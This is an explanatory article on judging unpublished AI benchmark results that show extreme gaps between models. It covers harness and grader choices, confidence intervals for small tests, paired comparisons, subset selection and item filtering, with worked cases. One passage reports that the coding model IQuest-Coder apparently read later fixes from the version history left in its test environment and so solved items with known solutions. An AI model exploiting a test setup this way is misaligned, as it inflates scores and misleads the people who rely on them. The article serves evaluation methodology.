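# How to judge an unpublished benchmark result that shows an extreme gap between frontier AI models

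## What a benchmark score is and what an unpublished one leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare AI models. A model's score is usually the share of items it gets right, so a model with 60 correct answers out of 80 scores 75%. Benchmarks have influenced AI research for decades, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes two turning points. In 1987, the first speech benchmark from the US military research agency DARPA showed that the leading AI methods did no better than simple statistics, which helped to cause a long slump in funding. In 2012, a neural network's win on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, started the boom in deep learning.

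Companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their day, now announce benchmark scores with their releases. Developers, researchers and anonymous accounts also report that one model beat another by a huge margin on a test that nobody else can see or repeat. Here, an unpublished evaluation means a test whose result is public while the items, the model, the setup or the records needed to check it are not. The missing material matters because people make choices at every stage between the first question and the final percentage.

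### How a score comes about

Benchmark developers write or collect the items and decide which ones to keep. Traditionally, they chose text-only items that were short, easy to grade and easier for human experts than for models. The research organisation Epoch AI declares this recipe obsolete in *RIP classic benchmarks*. The choice of subject also matters. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) built a benchmark from eleven fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where advanced AI pays off quickly.

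Two models can swap places in a ranking when the task changes. In D20 Bench's *Independent Analysis of AI Game Masters*, where models run a fantasy role-playing game, Grok 4.7 came first of nine with a score of 95, against 92 for Claude Opus 5.5. In Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026), where professional designers compare work made for real client briefs, Opus came fourth and Grok fifteenth of 17 entries. Both results can be right, but reporting only one would give a lopsided picture.

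A harness, the software around a model during a test, then presents the items and sets the prompts, tools, memory and limits. Harnesses can differ even for a plain multiple-choice test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The programs differ in the wording of the instructions and in the default temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. On tests where the model works as an agent with tools, changing only the harness can move a score by as much as 15 percentage points.

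The model answers within limits on time, attempts and tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) gave 16 models one scored attempt each at 55 programming puzzles, with 10 to 45 minutes per puzzle. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research problems that allows 12 hours and access to Nvidia's H100 processors. A capable model can fail if the limits are too low. Epoch AI found that the open model gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to run GPQA-Diamond properly, and that some companies hosting the model allow fewer.

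The number of attempts allowed per item can change a score greatly. If a model solves an item with probability p on one try, the chance that at least one of k independent tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3 for every item and k = 5, that is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. Two honest testers could therefore report 30% and 83% for the same model on the same items if one counts a single try and the other counts any success in five.

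Next, a grader marks the answers. The grader may be a program that looks for the letter of the right option, a suite of tests that runs the model's code, a second language model, or a person. Epoch AI warns that the choice of grading model can have a sizable effect on the score. D20 Bench grades with code instead of an AI judge. Contra Labs relies on 68 designers, who cast 4,311 votes without knowing who or what had made each design.

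The last step is averaging the results, and someone has to decide which ones to count. When OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs to repair, it ran only 477 because of infrastructure trouble. Suppose a model repairs 334 of the 477, which is 70.0%. Its score on all 500 would be 66.8% if the 23 missing bugs counted as failures and 71.4% if it had repaired them all. A reader who knows that 23 bugs are missing can work out these bounds, which are narrow in this case.

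Some publishers also combine several benchmarks into an index, whose scores depend on how the benchmarks are combined. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, entered the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis in fourth place in October 2026. Pearl (2026) reports in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* that it lost that place the following week, when the firm updated the index.

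### How large a gap is extreme

An extreme gap is a reported difference of several-fold, or of tens of percentage points, between models of the same generation. A gap can be extreme by one measure and not the other. Scores of 2% and 10% differ fivefold but by only eight points, while scores of 60% and 90% differ by 30 points but only by a factor of 1.5. On GDPx the best model scores 12%, so no two models can be more than 12 points apart, though one may well score many times as much as another.

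A percentage point doesn't always represent the same difference in ability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that a benchmark may have many tasks of similar difficulty. Two models that differ slightly in ability, one just below the level those tasks require and one just above it, can then get very different scores.

Some leaderboards rank models by Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess, instead of by percentage scores. On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads another by d points should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their head-to-head comparisons. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led a leaderboard for building 3D scenes by 67 points in November 2026. That is a clear but ordinary lead, equivalent to winning about 60% of comparisons.

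### Four kinds of unpublished evaluation

A developer may run a public benchmark in private and announce only the score. Outsiders can read the test items, but they cannot see the harness, the number of attempts, the transcripts or any runs that the developer discarded. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench in its developer's own run. An outside programmer known as Xeophon then found that the test environment apparently contained the software's full version history, including later fixes, and that the model had read solutions there. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* notes that the model had attracted much attention in the days before the flaw was discovered. By contrast, Epoch AI runs its own evaluations on a harness called Inspect, with documented settings that stay the same across models.

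Readers cannot see the items in a private benchmark. Evaluators have a good reason to withhold them, since models learn from text on the internet and a published question can end up in their training data. Some evaluators publish part of the tasks and hold back the rest. *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* describes this compromise, in which a model's advantage on the public part over the private part gives an estimate of how much prior exposure helped. But a reader who cannot see the items cannot tell whether they are hard, varied or correctly marked, or whether they happen to suit one model. The reader must also trust that the private part has stayed private.

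Everything about a test of an unreleased model can be public except the model itself. The top entry on the Contra Labs leaderboard is Gestalt, whose maker has not come forward. Readers can study the method and the designs, but they cannot run Gestalt, and they do not know what it costs to run or whether the public will ever be able to use it. Some output can be checked without the model, as a mathematician can check a proof. *OpenAI Smuggled the Announcement of Astra, Its Next AI Model* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI credited a set of mathematical results to an internal version of its coming model Astra. A benchmark percentage alone gives readers no such output to check.

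Even a released product's name may not identify the model that answered. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *Claude Mythos 5发布！5000万行代码1天搞定* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes questions that trigger its risk filter to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A Fable 5 score on cybersecurity questions, for example, could therefore include answers from Opus.

A leaked figure or screenshot may come with no supporting material, and some leaks don't include a figure at all. In March 2026 an error in Anthropic's publishing system exposed a draft blog post about a model named Claude Mythos. In the draft, Anthropic claimed "dramatically higher scores" in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity than Claude Opus 4.6, its best model until then. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) gives no number for any of these areas.

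### True, credible and checkable

People often confuse whether a claim like this is true, credible or checkable. It is true if the models performed as stated, credible if what the reader can see supports it well, and checkable if an outsider has a practical way to find out if it is false.

The Mythos draft was credible in March 2026 because Anthropic confirmed to Nolan that it was testing the model and considered it a step change. The draft's claim was hardly checkable, because only a small group of early customers had access outside Anthropic and "dramatically higher" specifies no minimum score that a result could fall short of. The IQuest-Coder score was checkable, and the check did not support it. A true claim may be neither credible nor checkable, since a developer who keeps every record secret may still have measured accurately. Until someone checks a checkable claim, it still rests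 on its author's word, although an author who gives critics the means to refute it takes a risk that an anonymous author avoids.

A leaderboard image that spread in November 2026 contained almost nothing a reader could check. The X account MotionViz posted it on 20 November, with a model called "Claude Saga 6" at the top. The model had 2294 points, 580 more than Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released eleven days earlier. On the Elo scale, a 580-point lead means winning about 97% of comparisons. *Claude Saga 6神秘現身？* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese daily Liberty Times (自由時報), traced the rumour to this post.

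The image came with no items or votes, and nobody outside could run the model, so readers could only check whether any public leaderboard had such an entry. 自由時報 found that several scores in the image were close to those on the Contra Labs leaderboard, where the leader was Gestalt with 1932. Subtracting 580 from 2294 leaves 1714 for Fable 5.2, one point above the 1713 that Contra Labs listed for it on 19 November. Most likely someone added an invented entry to a real table.

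As of 25 November, neither Anthropic's announcements nor its model documentation for programmers mentioned a Saga 6. The poster later joked that their spoof posts are the ones that go viral, which is close to an admission, and no confirmation has surfaced as of early December. The claim is almost certainly false, but outsiders can't fully check it because they can't show that Anthropic has no such model in-house.

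Gestalt was the surprising leader of the genuine leaderboard. It scored 218 points above Fable 5.2, for an expected win rate of about 78%, and 192 points above the designs by human professionals, for about 75%. In direct comparisons with those human designs, it won 20 of 28, or 71%, close to the expected rate. Although Gestalt is also a secret model, Contra Labs gives the number of briefs, judges and votes behind its claim, and readers can at least check whether the figures are consistent.

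### An invented example

Suppose a developer announces that its unreleased model A solved 21 of 25 items, or 84%, and that a rival company's model B solved 3 of 25, or 12%. The items came from a private set of 300. The gap is 72 percentage points, or sevenfold, and the announcement combines a private benchmark with an unreleased model. The size of the test is realistic, since FrontierML also has 25 items. A reader would need to know:

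- who picked the 25 items out of the 300, by what rule, and whether they did so before seeing any results;
- whether A and B faced the same 25, and how they did on the other 275 if anyone ran those;
- who wrote the items, and whether the people who trained A had seen the questions or the answers;
- which version of B the developer tested, through which hosting company, and whether another model answered any of the questions in its place;
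- what prompts, tools, time, tokens and attempts each model had;
- who or what marked the answers, and whether the marker knew which model had written them;
- how many of B's 22 failures were wrong answers, and how many were refusals, cut-off replies or technical errors;
- what other models and human experts score on the same items;
- how many other tests or runs the developer carried out and did not report;
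- whether anyone whom the developer neither employs nor controls has seen the items and transcripts, or could repeat the test.

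## How much a small number of questions can show

In the invented example, model A solved 21 of 25 items and model B solved 3. A different 25 items from the same private set would probably have given somewhat different totals. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapts methods from other experimental sciences to estimate how much such totals could vary. It treats the items as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of similar items. A model's true score is the share of that population it would get right, and its score on the sample is an estimate of that share.

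### The standard error of a score

A benchmark has n items, and a model with a true score of p gets each one right with probability p. A right answer earns a mark of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so the average mark is p. Variance measures the spread of the marks as their mean squared distance from that average. A mark is 1 − p above the average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p, so the variance of one mark is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

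If the marks are independent, their variances add up, so the number of right answers has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n turns it into a score and divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is the typical distance between a score on a sample of questions and the true score. Calculating it requires the true score, which is unknown, so evaluators usually use the observed score instead. When samples are large, about 95% of observed scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true score, so the usual 95% confidence interval is the observed score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true score.

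| Items | SE for a score of 50% | SE for 20% or 80% | SE for 5% or 95% | 95% margin for a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.0 points | 8.0 | 4.4 | ±19.6 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 | ±9.8 |
| 300 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 | ±5.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 | ±3.1 |

An evaluator needs four times as many items to halve the error. This makes small differences expensive to measure. Miller calculates how many items a test needs to detect a true gap of size d in 80% of cases, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap:

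n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/d²

Here v is the variance, from item to item, of the difference between the two models' marks. With v = 1/9 and a gap of 3 points, the answer is about 969 items. (The conditions that Miller describes actually give v = 1/12, which lowers the figure to about 730.)

Detecting an extreme gap takes far fewer items. Plain right-or-wrong marks are noisier than the ones in that calculation, and in another of Miller's examples they raise v to 4/9. Even then, by the formula, 14 items are enough to detect a gap of 50 points. That number is rough because the formula assumes large samples, but it explains why a very small test can show whether a huge gap exists.

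### Where the usual interval fails

If a model solves all 25 items, the formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0/25), which is zero, and an interval from 100% to 100%. That is more certainty than 25 items can justify. Model B's score of 12% has a standard error of 6.5 points, so the usual interval runs from −0.7% to 24.7%, even though no model can score below zero. With 25 items, the usual interval extends past 0% or 100% for any score below about 13% or above about 87%, except at exactly 0% and 100%, where it has zero width.

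The problem extends beyond these odd cases. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 test results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items, for imaginary models whose true scores they knew, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true score. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which evaluators compute by repeatedly resampling the marks they already have, were also too narrow.

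Miller recommends the usual formula for tests with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works for thousands of questions but advise against it below a few hundred. They decline to name an exact cut-off because better methods are just as easy to use and do no worse on large tests.

One of those methods is the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. The usual interval takes its standard error from the observed score, which may be far off. Wilson's method goes through the possible true scores instead. For each candidate p, it works out the standard error that p itself would produce, and keeps p if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Writing s for the observed score and z for 1.96, the limits are the values of p that solve (s − p)² = z²p(1 − p)/n. This is a quadratic equation, and its solutions are:

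(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The centre of the interval is a little closer to 50% than the observed score. It is almost the score the model would have with two more right answers and two more wrong ones. The limits never go below 0% or above 100%, and a score of 25 out of 25 now gives an interval from 87% to 100%.

In the simulations, the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian method both captured the true score about as often as they should. The Bayesian method starts by treating every true score from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. The older Clopper-Pearson "exact" method captures the true score at least 95% of the time, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary.

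### What 21 against 3 can show

For model A, s is 0.84 and n is 25. The Wilson interval is centred at 79.5% and extends 14.1 points each way, from about 65% to 94%. Model B's interval is centred at 17.1% and extends 12.9 points each way, from about 4% to 30%.

The two intervals are far apart. If the models had the same true score, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a million such tests. So 25 items, if they were drawn fairly, are enough to show that A is much better than B on items of this kind.

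So few questions can't show how much better A is than B. Bowyer and colleagues mention Robert Newcombe's method for estimating the difference between two scores, which builds on the two Wilson intervals. Here it gives a range of 46 to 84 points. The ratio is even less certain because it depends so heavily on B's three successes, and a standard approximation puts it anywhere from 2.4-fold to 20-fold. A headline that gives only the multiple doesn't show how much it depends on one item. If B had solved two items, "sevenfold" would have become 10.5-fold, and if it had solved four, 5.25-fold.

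The same percentages on all 300 items would be much more informative. A's interval would shrink to 79–88% and B's to 9–16%.

However, an interval does not correct for a biased set-up, such as one in which the developer picked items that it knew B would fail or cut B's answers off too early. Testing a thousand items in the same way would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

### Two models on the same items

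The calculation so far treats A's and B's results as two separate samples. If both models faced the same 25 items, an evaluator can compare them item by item, which statisticians call a paired comparison. Each item counts as 1 if only A solved it, −1 if only B did, and 0 if both or neither did. The average is still 72 points, but the standard error now depends on which items each model solved:

SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B

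In this formula, r is the correlation between the two models' marks. Models usually do badly on many of the same questions, which makes r positive and reduces the error. Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision because it needs no extra testing.

A's 21 correct answers and B's 3 could overlap in several ways. If A solved everything that B solved, then A alone solved 18 items and B alone solved none, and the standard error of the gap is about 9 points. If B's three successes were all among the four items that A missed, then A alone solved 21 and B alone solved 3, and the standard error is about 13 points, compared with 10 for two separate samples. The second case would also matter to a customer, since B could do work that A couldn't.

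An announcement that gives only the two totals doesn't show which pattern occurred. In this example, the conclusion is the same either way. If each of the 24 items on which the models differ were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 3, in either direction, would occur only about once in 3,600 tries.

Pairing matters more when scores are close. Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, and gives them results on three real benchmarks. Dreadnought leads on two of them, but the only clear result favours Galleon, which leads by 2.5 points on the 5,000 questions of MATH, with a paired interval from 1.2 to 3.8 points. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, which has only 164 coding questions, and the interval runs from a 1.0-point deficit to a 7.2-point lead. Its lead on the other benchmark could also be noise.

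### Items that come in groups

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks break that assumption by asking several questions about one text or by translating one problem into several languages. A model that misreads the text will probably get most of those questions wrong, so the benchmark provides less information than the same number of independent questions would.

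DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller calculated the standard error of an Anthropic model's score as 0.44 points with the usual formula and 1.34 points, about three times as much, with one that allows for questions being grouped by passage. The 9,622 questions were therefore about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, allowing for grouping raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error hardly changed.

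For groups of equal size m, grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is now the correlation between marks within a group. Suppose the 25 items in the invented example came from five source documents, with five questions on each and a correlation of 0.5. The variance triples, so the 25 items give only about as much information as eight independent ones. The standard error of A's score rises from 7.3 to 12.7 points.

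Private tests run this risk because a small team often writes many variations on a few ideas. Readers who can't see the questions can't count the ideas behind them, so the publisher should report that count too. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies the same thinking to planning and treats the number of sources as something evaluators choose in advance. Bowyer and colleagues found that when there are few groups, even the formula with the grouping correction gives intervals that are too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that estimates how much the groups differ gave accurate intervals at every sample size they tried.

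### The same model on another day

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may solve an item in one run and fail it in the next. The variance of a score therefore has two parts, one from the choice of items and one from luck on each item. Repeated runs reduce only the part from luck. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the items, and luck accounts for two thirds of the variance. Averaging two answers per item cuts the total variance by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of runs can remove the third that comes from the choice of items.

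On those assumptions, 25 items with one answer each give a standard error of 10 points, and four answers each reduce it to 7.1. A hundred different items with one answer each would reduce it to 5. A developer who runs 25 items four times and reports "100 trials" therefore overstates the result's precision.

Some testers set the temperature to zero to remove the randomness. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test and can make scores differ more from item to item. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time on an item might become right every time.

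Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much scores vary by chance. They ran nine small open models 20 times each on several maths tests, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices. One test was AIME 2024, a US school contest with 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, although most values for such small tests in their results table lie between 2 and 8.

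One of these models, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so a single run could easily score from 19% to 38%. The usual standard error for that score on 30 problems is larger, at 8.3 points, because it also includes the uncertainty from which problems were chosen.

Swings of this size can make a model look modestly better when it isn't. Open-RS is a family of models trained further from that same DeepSeek model, with reported improvements of 10 to 15% on several maths tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on AIME 2024, the three Open-RS models beat the original by between 0.2 and 2.6 points, which is within the range of random variation. DeepScaleR, also trained from the DeepSeek model, still led the original by 8.3 points. The researchers recommend at least ten runs on tests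 this small.

This kind of luck can't explain a 72-point gap, which is several times larger than the biggest measured swings. But when the weaker model solves only a few items, luck can easily turn a threefold gap into a fivefold one.

### Which question the interval answers

In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published guidance that separates two meanings of a score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the items in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method, and NIST's *New Report* summarises it.

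Benchmark accuracy, a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, is uncertain only because results vary randomly between runs, so enough runs can measure it precisely. Generalized accuracy, its accuracy on questions of that kind, is also uncertain because the evaluators might have drawn different questions. The usual confidence interval is appropriate for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without any clear difference on questions of that kind.

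The guidance also recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each item's difficulty along with each AI model's ability. NIST tried them on results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond. They gave narrower intervals than simple averaging when their assumptions held. They can also separate luck from differences between items. A group of AI models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy task, their answers to each penguin question were more consistent from run to run, but their success varied more between questions. Tasks with the same average score can therefore differ in whether they need more items or more runs.

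To use such methods, an outsider needs the score for every item in every run, which an announcement of 84% against 12% doesn't include. Readers also can't tell from the announcement whether the developer means that A beat B on these 25 items or that A is better at this kind of work.

### Six problems from the 2025 US Olympiad

A very small test showed a real extreme gap in spring 2025. MathArena, a project that tests language models on newly released maths contests, gave eight leading models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. The contest asks for full proofs, so a lucky final answer isn't enough. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 24%, while none of the others reached 5%.

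Each model attempted every problem four times. Four judges, all with experience in national Olympiad teams or the final selection for them, marked each proof out of seven points. Two judges marked each problem independently, following a scheme the team had written in advance, and the team published their notes.

| Model | Problem 1 (of 7) | Problem 4 (of 7) | Other four problems (of 28) | Total (of 42) | Total with o3-mini as grader |
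|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 19.3 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 15.1 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 23.8 |

Gemini scored five times as much as the runners-up, and nearly all of its points came from two problems. The gap on these six problems is too large to come from luck between runs. Gemini averaged 6.5 out of 7 over four attempts at the first problem, while Grok 3 averaged 2.0 and R1 averaged 0.5.

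The gap is much weaker evidence about Olympiad problems in general. The 24 attempts are four tries at each of six problems, so the effective sample is closer to six than to 24. A rough 95% interval for Gemini's lead over R1, calculated from the six differences between their scores, runs from −17 to +55 points. If harder problems had replaced the first and fourth, all eight models might have scored close to zero.

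The judges were not supposed to know which model had written a proof, but the team added Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 after the first round of grading, so those two were not fully anonymous. This could have slightly changed the marks of Gemini, the leader, but it is unlikely to have produced the gap, because Gemini earned at least six of the seven points in six separate attempts, and readers can check the judges' reasons.

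The last column of the table shows how much more the choice of grader mattered. When Petrov and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini mark the same proofs, Gemini scored only 0.3 points above R1, instead of five times as high, and QwQ came first. Both AI graders in the study often gave credit for unjustified steps and inflated scores by a factor of up to 20. Confidence intervals would not have revealed the grader's effect, because the proofs and the number of problems were the same.

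Later results supported Gemini's lead over the models it was first compared with, but other models soon matched it. In a later version of the study, which covers eleven models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and the May 2025 release of R1 share the top group with Gemini. In July, MathArena tested models on the six new problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro again came first among the models already available, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*. A second set of problems is better evidence of general ability than more runs on the first. Gemini's score was still modest, since *MathArena* (2025) reports scores below 40% for every model it tested on that contest.

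Epoch AI also suggests why the gap closed so quickly. Models such as o3-mini already seemed to have much of the ability needed to solve many of the US problems, and minor improvements could be enough for them to succeed. The difference in scores had therefore exaggerated the difference in ability.

In spring 2025, Petrov and colleagues concluded that language models were inadequate for rigorous mathematics. That July, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a stronger version of Gemini had reached that standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 US Olympiad. By then, automatic graders gave almost every proof the same mark as the human judges did.

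## How the choice of questions and results can create a gap

The confidence intervals for models A and B assume that only chance decided which of the 300 private items went into the test. If the developer chose the items instead, two equally good models could get the announced scores. Suppose both models solve 75 of the 300 items, only A solves another 75, only B solves another 75, and neither solves the remaining 75, so each model solves 150 in total. A developer who has seen these results can pick 18 items that only A solved, 3 that both solved and 4 that neither solved. On those 25 items, A gets the announced 84% and B gets the announced 12%.

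Nothing in that announcement would be false, and outsiders who reran both models on the 25 items might well confirm much of the gap. They would find the problem only by testing the other 275 items or by learning how the developer picked the 25.

### Four kinds of subset

Testers often run only part of a benchmark, usually to save money or time. Whether the score represents the full benchmark depends on how and when they chose that part.

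| Subset | What decides which items stay | What a report should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random draw before the test | The size of the full set and of the draw, how and when the draw took place, and whether anyone drew more than once |
| Practical | What the tester can run, such as text-only items | The reason for each exclusion, the number of items left out, and whether every model faced the same list |
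| Predictive | An algorithm that looks for items that together predict the full score | Which models' results the algorithm learned from, how it weights the items, and how large its errors are on stronger models |
| After the fact | Someone who has seen the scores, or a rule that uses them | The rule, the models whose scores it used, and every model's score on the full set |

### Devin and a random quarter of SWE-bench

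In March 2024 the start-up Cognition launched Devin, an AI agent for software development, and claimed an extreme gap over earlier systems. It reported in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in SWE-bench, against 1.96% for the previous best system. The benchmark contains 2,294 real issues from open-source Python projects, but Cognition tested Devin on only 570 of them. According to its *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Cognition used a random sample of about a quarter of the issues to save time, and Devin resolved 79 of them.

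The Wilson interval for 79 successes out of 570 is 11% to 17%, so chance in the selection of issues can't explain a sevenfold lead. This conclusion depends on Cognition having drawn the issues at random. If it had picked the 570 by hand, the 79 successes would have guaranteed a score of only 3.4% on the full benchmark. Cognition also published its harness and Devin's code edits, so outsiders could check the successes.

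The size of the gap depended more on the baseline than on the sample. The 1.96% was the score of the language model Claude 2 when a search program picked out files for it. When testers told Claude 2 exactly which files to edit, it resolved 4.80%, which reduces Devin's lead from sevenfold to just under threefold. Cognition acknowledges that neither figure is strictly comparable with the score of Devin, an agent that can explore the code and run tests for up to 45 minutes.

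A later outside trial by the little-known site OraCore, *I Tested Devin on 10 Tasks. It Finished 3*, adds little evidence. It presents its result as in line with the SWE-bench score, but three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 60%, even if the reviewer had drawn the tasks at random. The trial also tested only Devin, so it can't confirm a gap between Devin and another system.

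### Items that a tester cannot run

Testers sometimes leave out items that don't work on their machines. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organisation runs only the 484 of the benchmark's 500 items that it has validated on its own infrastructure. Leaving out the other 16 can change a model's score by at most 3.2 points.

Excluding items is riskier when the reason is related to what the models can do. For example, a benchmark might have 60 text items and 40 image items. Models A and B each solve 30 of the text items, but A solves 32 of the image items and B solves only 4. A leads 62% to 34% on the full benchmark, but the two tie at 50% on a text-only version. A text-only version can also create a gap if one model is better with text and the other makes up for it with images. Two testers may even use different items under the same benchmark name, as OpenAI and Epoch AI did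 with the maths benchmark FrontierMath.

### Subsets designed to predict the full score

A hundred carefully chosen items can sometimes stand in for thousands. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, worked with the results of 395 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which gives the probability that a model solves an item as:

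p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α·θ + β))

Here θ is a list of the model's abilities, α describes how much the item depends on each ability, and β reflects the item's difficulty. The researchers estimated these values from past results, then sorted the items into 100 groups with similar α and β. They kept the most typical item from each group and weighted it by the group's share of the benchmark.

A new model answers only those 100 items. The method calculates the model's weighted score on them. It also uses the same answers to estimate the model's abilities and predict its results on the other items, then combines the two estimates. The average error on MMLU was about 2 points. The method also worked well when the researchers built it from older models and tested it on the newest quarter of the models. But they warned that a rapid increase in capability could cause larger errors, and advised updating the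 items regularly.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested that weakness in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, allowing each method 50 items per new model. In one experiment, they split the models at random, so the new models resembled the ones used to build the method. In the other, they built each method from the weaker half of the models and tested it on the top 30%.

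| Method | Average error on similar models (points) | Average error on stronger models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 50 random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| The blended tinyBenchmarks method | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Regression on 50 random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Random items with corrected predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The tinyBenchmarks method lost its advantage over a plain random sample when the new models were stronger. Regression, which learns from older models how scores on the chosen items relate to the full score, did far worse. The method in the last row also predicts the missing results, but then corrects the total by checking its predictions on the items that the new model answered. It beat plain random sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, by a modest margin.

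These results are consistent with the earlier success with recent models, since many recent models are no better than older ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) introduces a more accurate way to select questions, by looking for ones that track the total score without duplicating each other. The method loses that advantage when it has results from only a few earlier models to learn from.

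A designed subset is therefore useful for inexpensive, repeated tests of familiar kinds of models, such as successive versions of a model during training. A larger random sample is safer for a new model that may be far ahead of the rest. On the stronger models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 100 random items gave an average error of 3.1 points, which was smaller than any method achieved with 50 items.

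### Dropping the questions that a model solved

Benchmark developers often remove questions that current models already answer, because a question that every model solves can't separate them. If they use only one model as the filter, though, they put that model at a disadvantage. Let A solve a share a of the items, B a share b, and both models a share c. After someone drops every item that B solved, B's score on the rest is zero and A's is:

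(a − c) / (1 − b)

If models A and B each solve half the items in the full set, a benchmark that keeps only the items B failed will give B a score of 0%. A's score depends on how much their successes overlap. If their successes are unrelated, both solve 25% of the full set, and A scores 50% on the remaining items. If they tend to solve the same items and the overlap is 40% of the full set, A scores 20%. Both cases show a gap between models that did equally well on the full set.

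Part of this gap disappears if B is run again on the same items. B can sometimes solve some of the items it failed, but happened to fail them on the run that the developer used for filtering. If B's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the original items, it will solve about a third of the remaining ones on a second run. If A has the same chance as B on every item, A will also solve about a third. The filtered test would then show A at about 33% and B at 0% at first, but both at about 33% after B's second run.

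Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions released in 2025, excluded candidate questions that leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered correctly in testing. Those models' very low scores on the finished exam therefore partly reflect this filter, as does any claim that a later model scored many times higher than they did.

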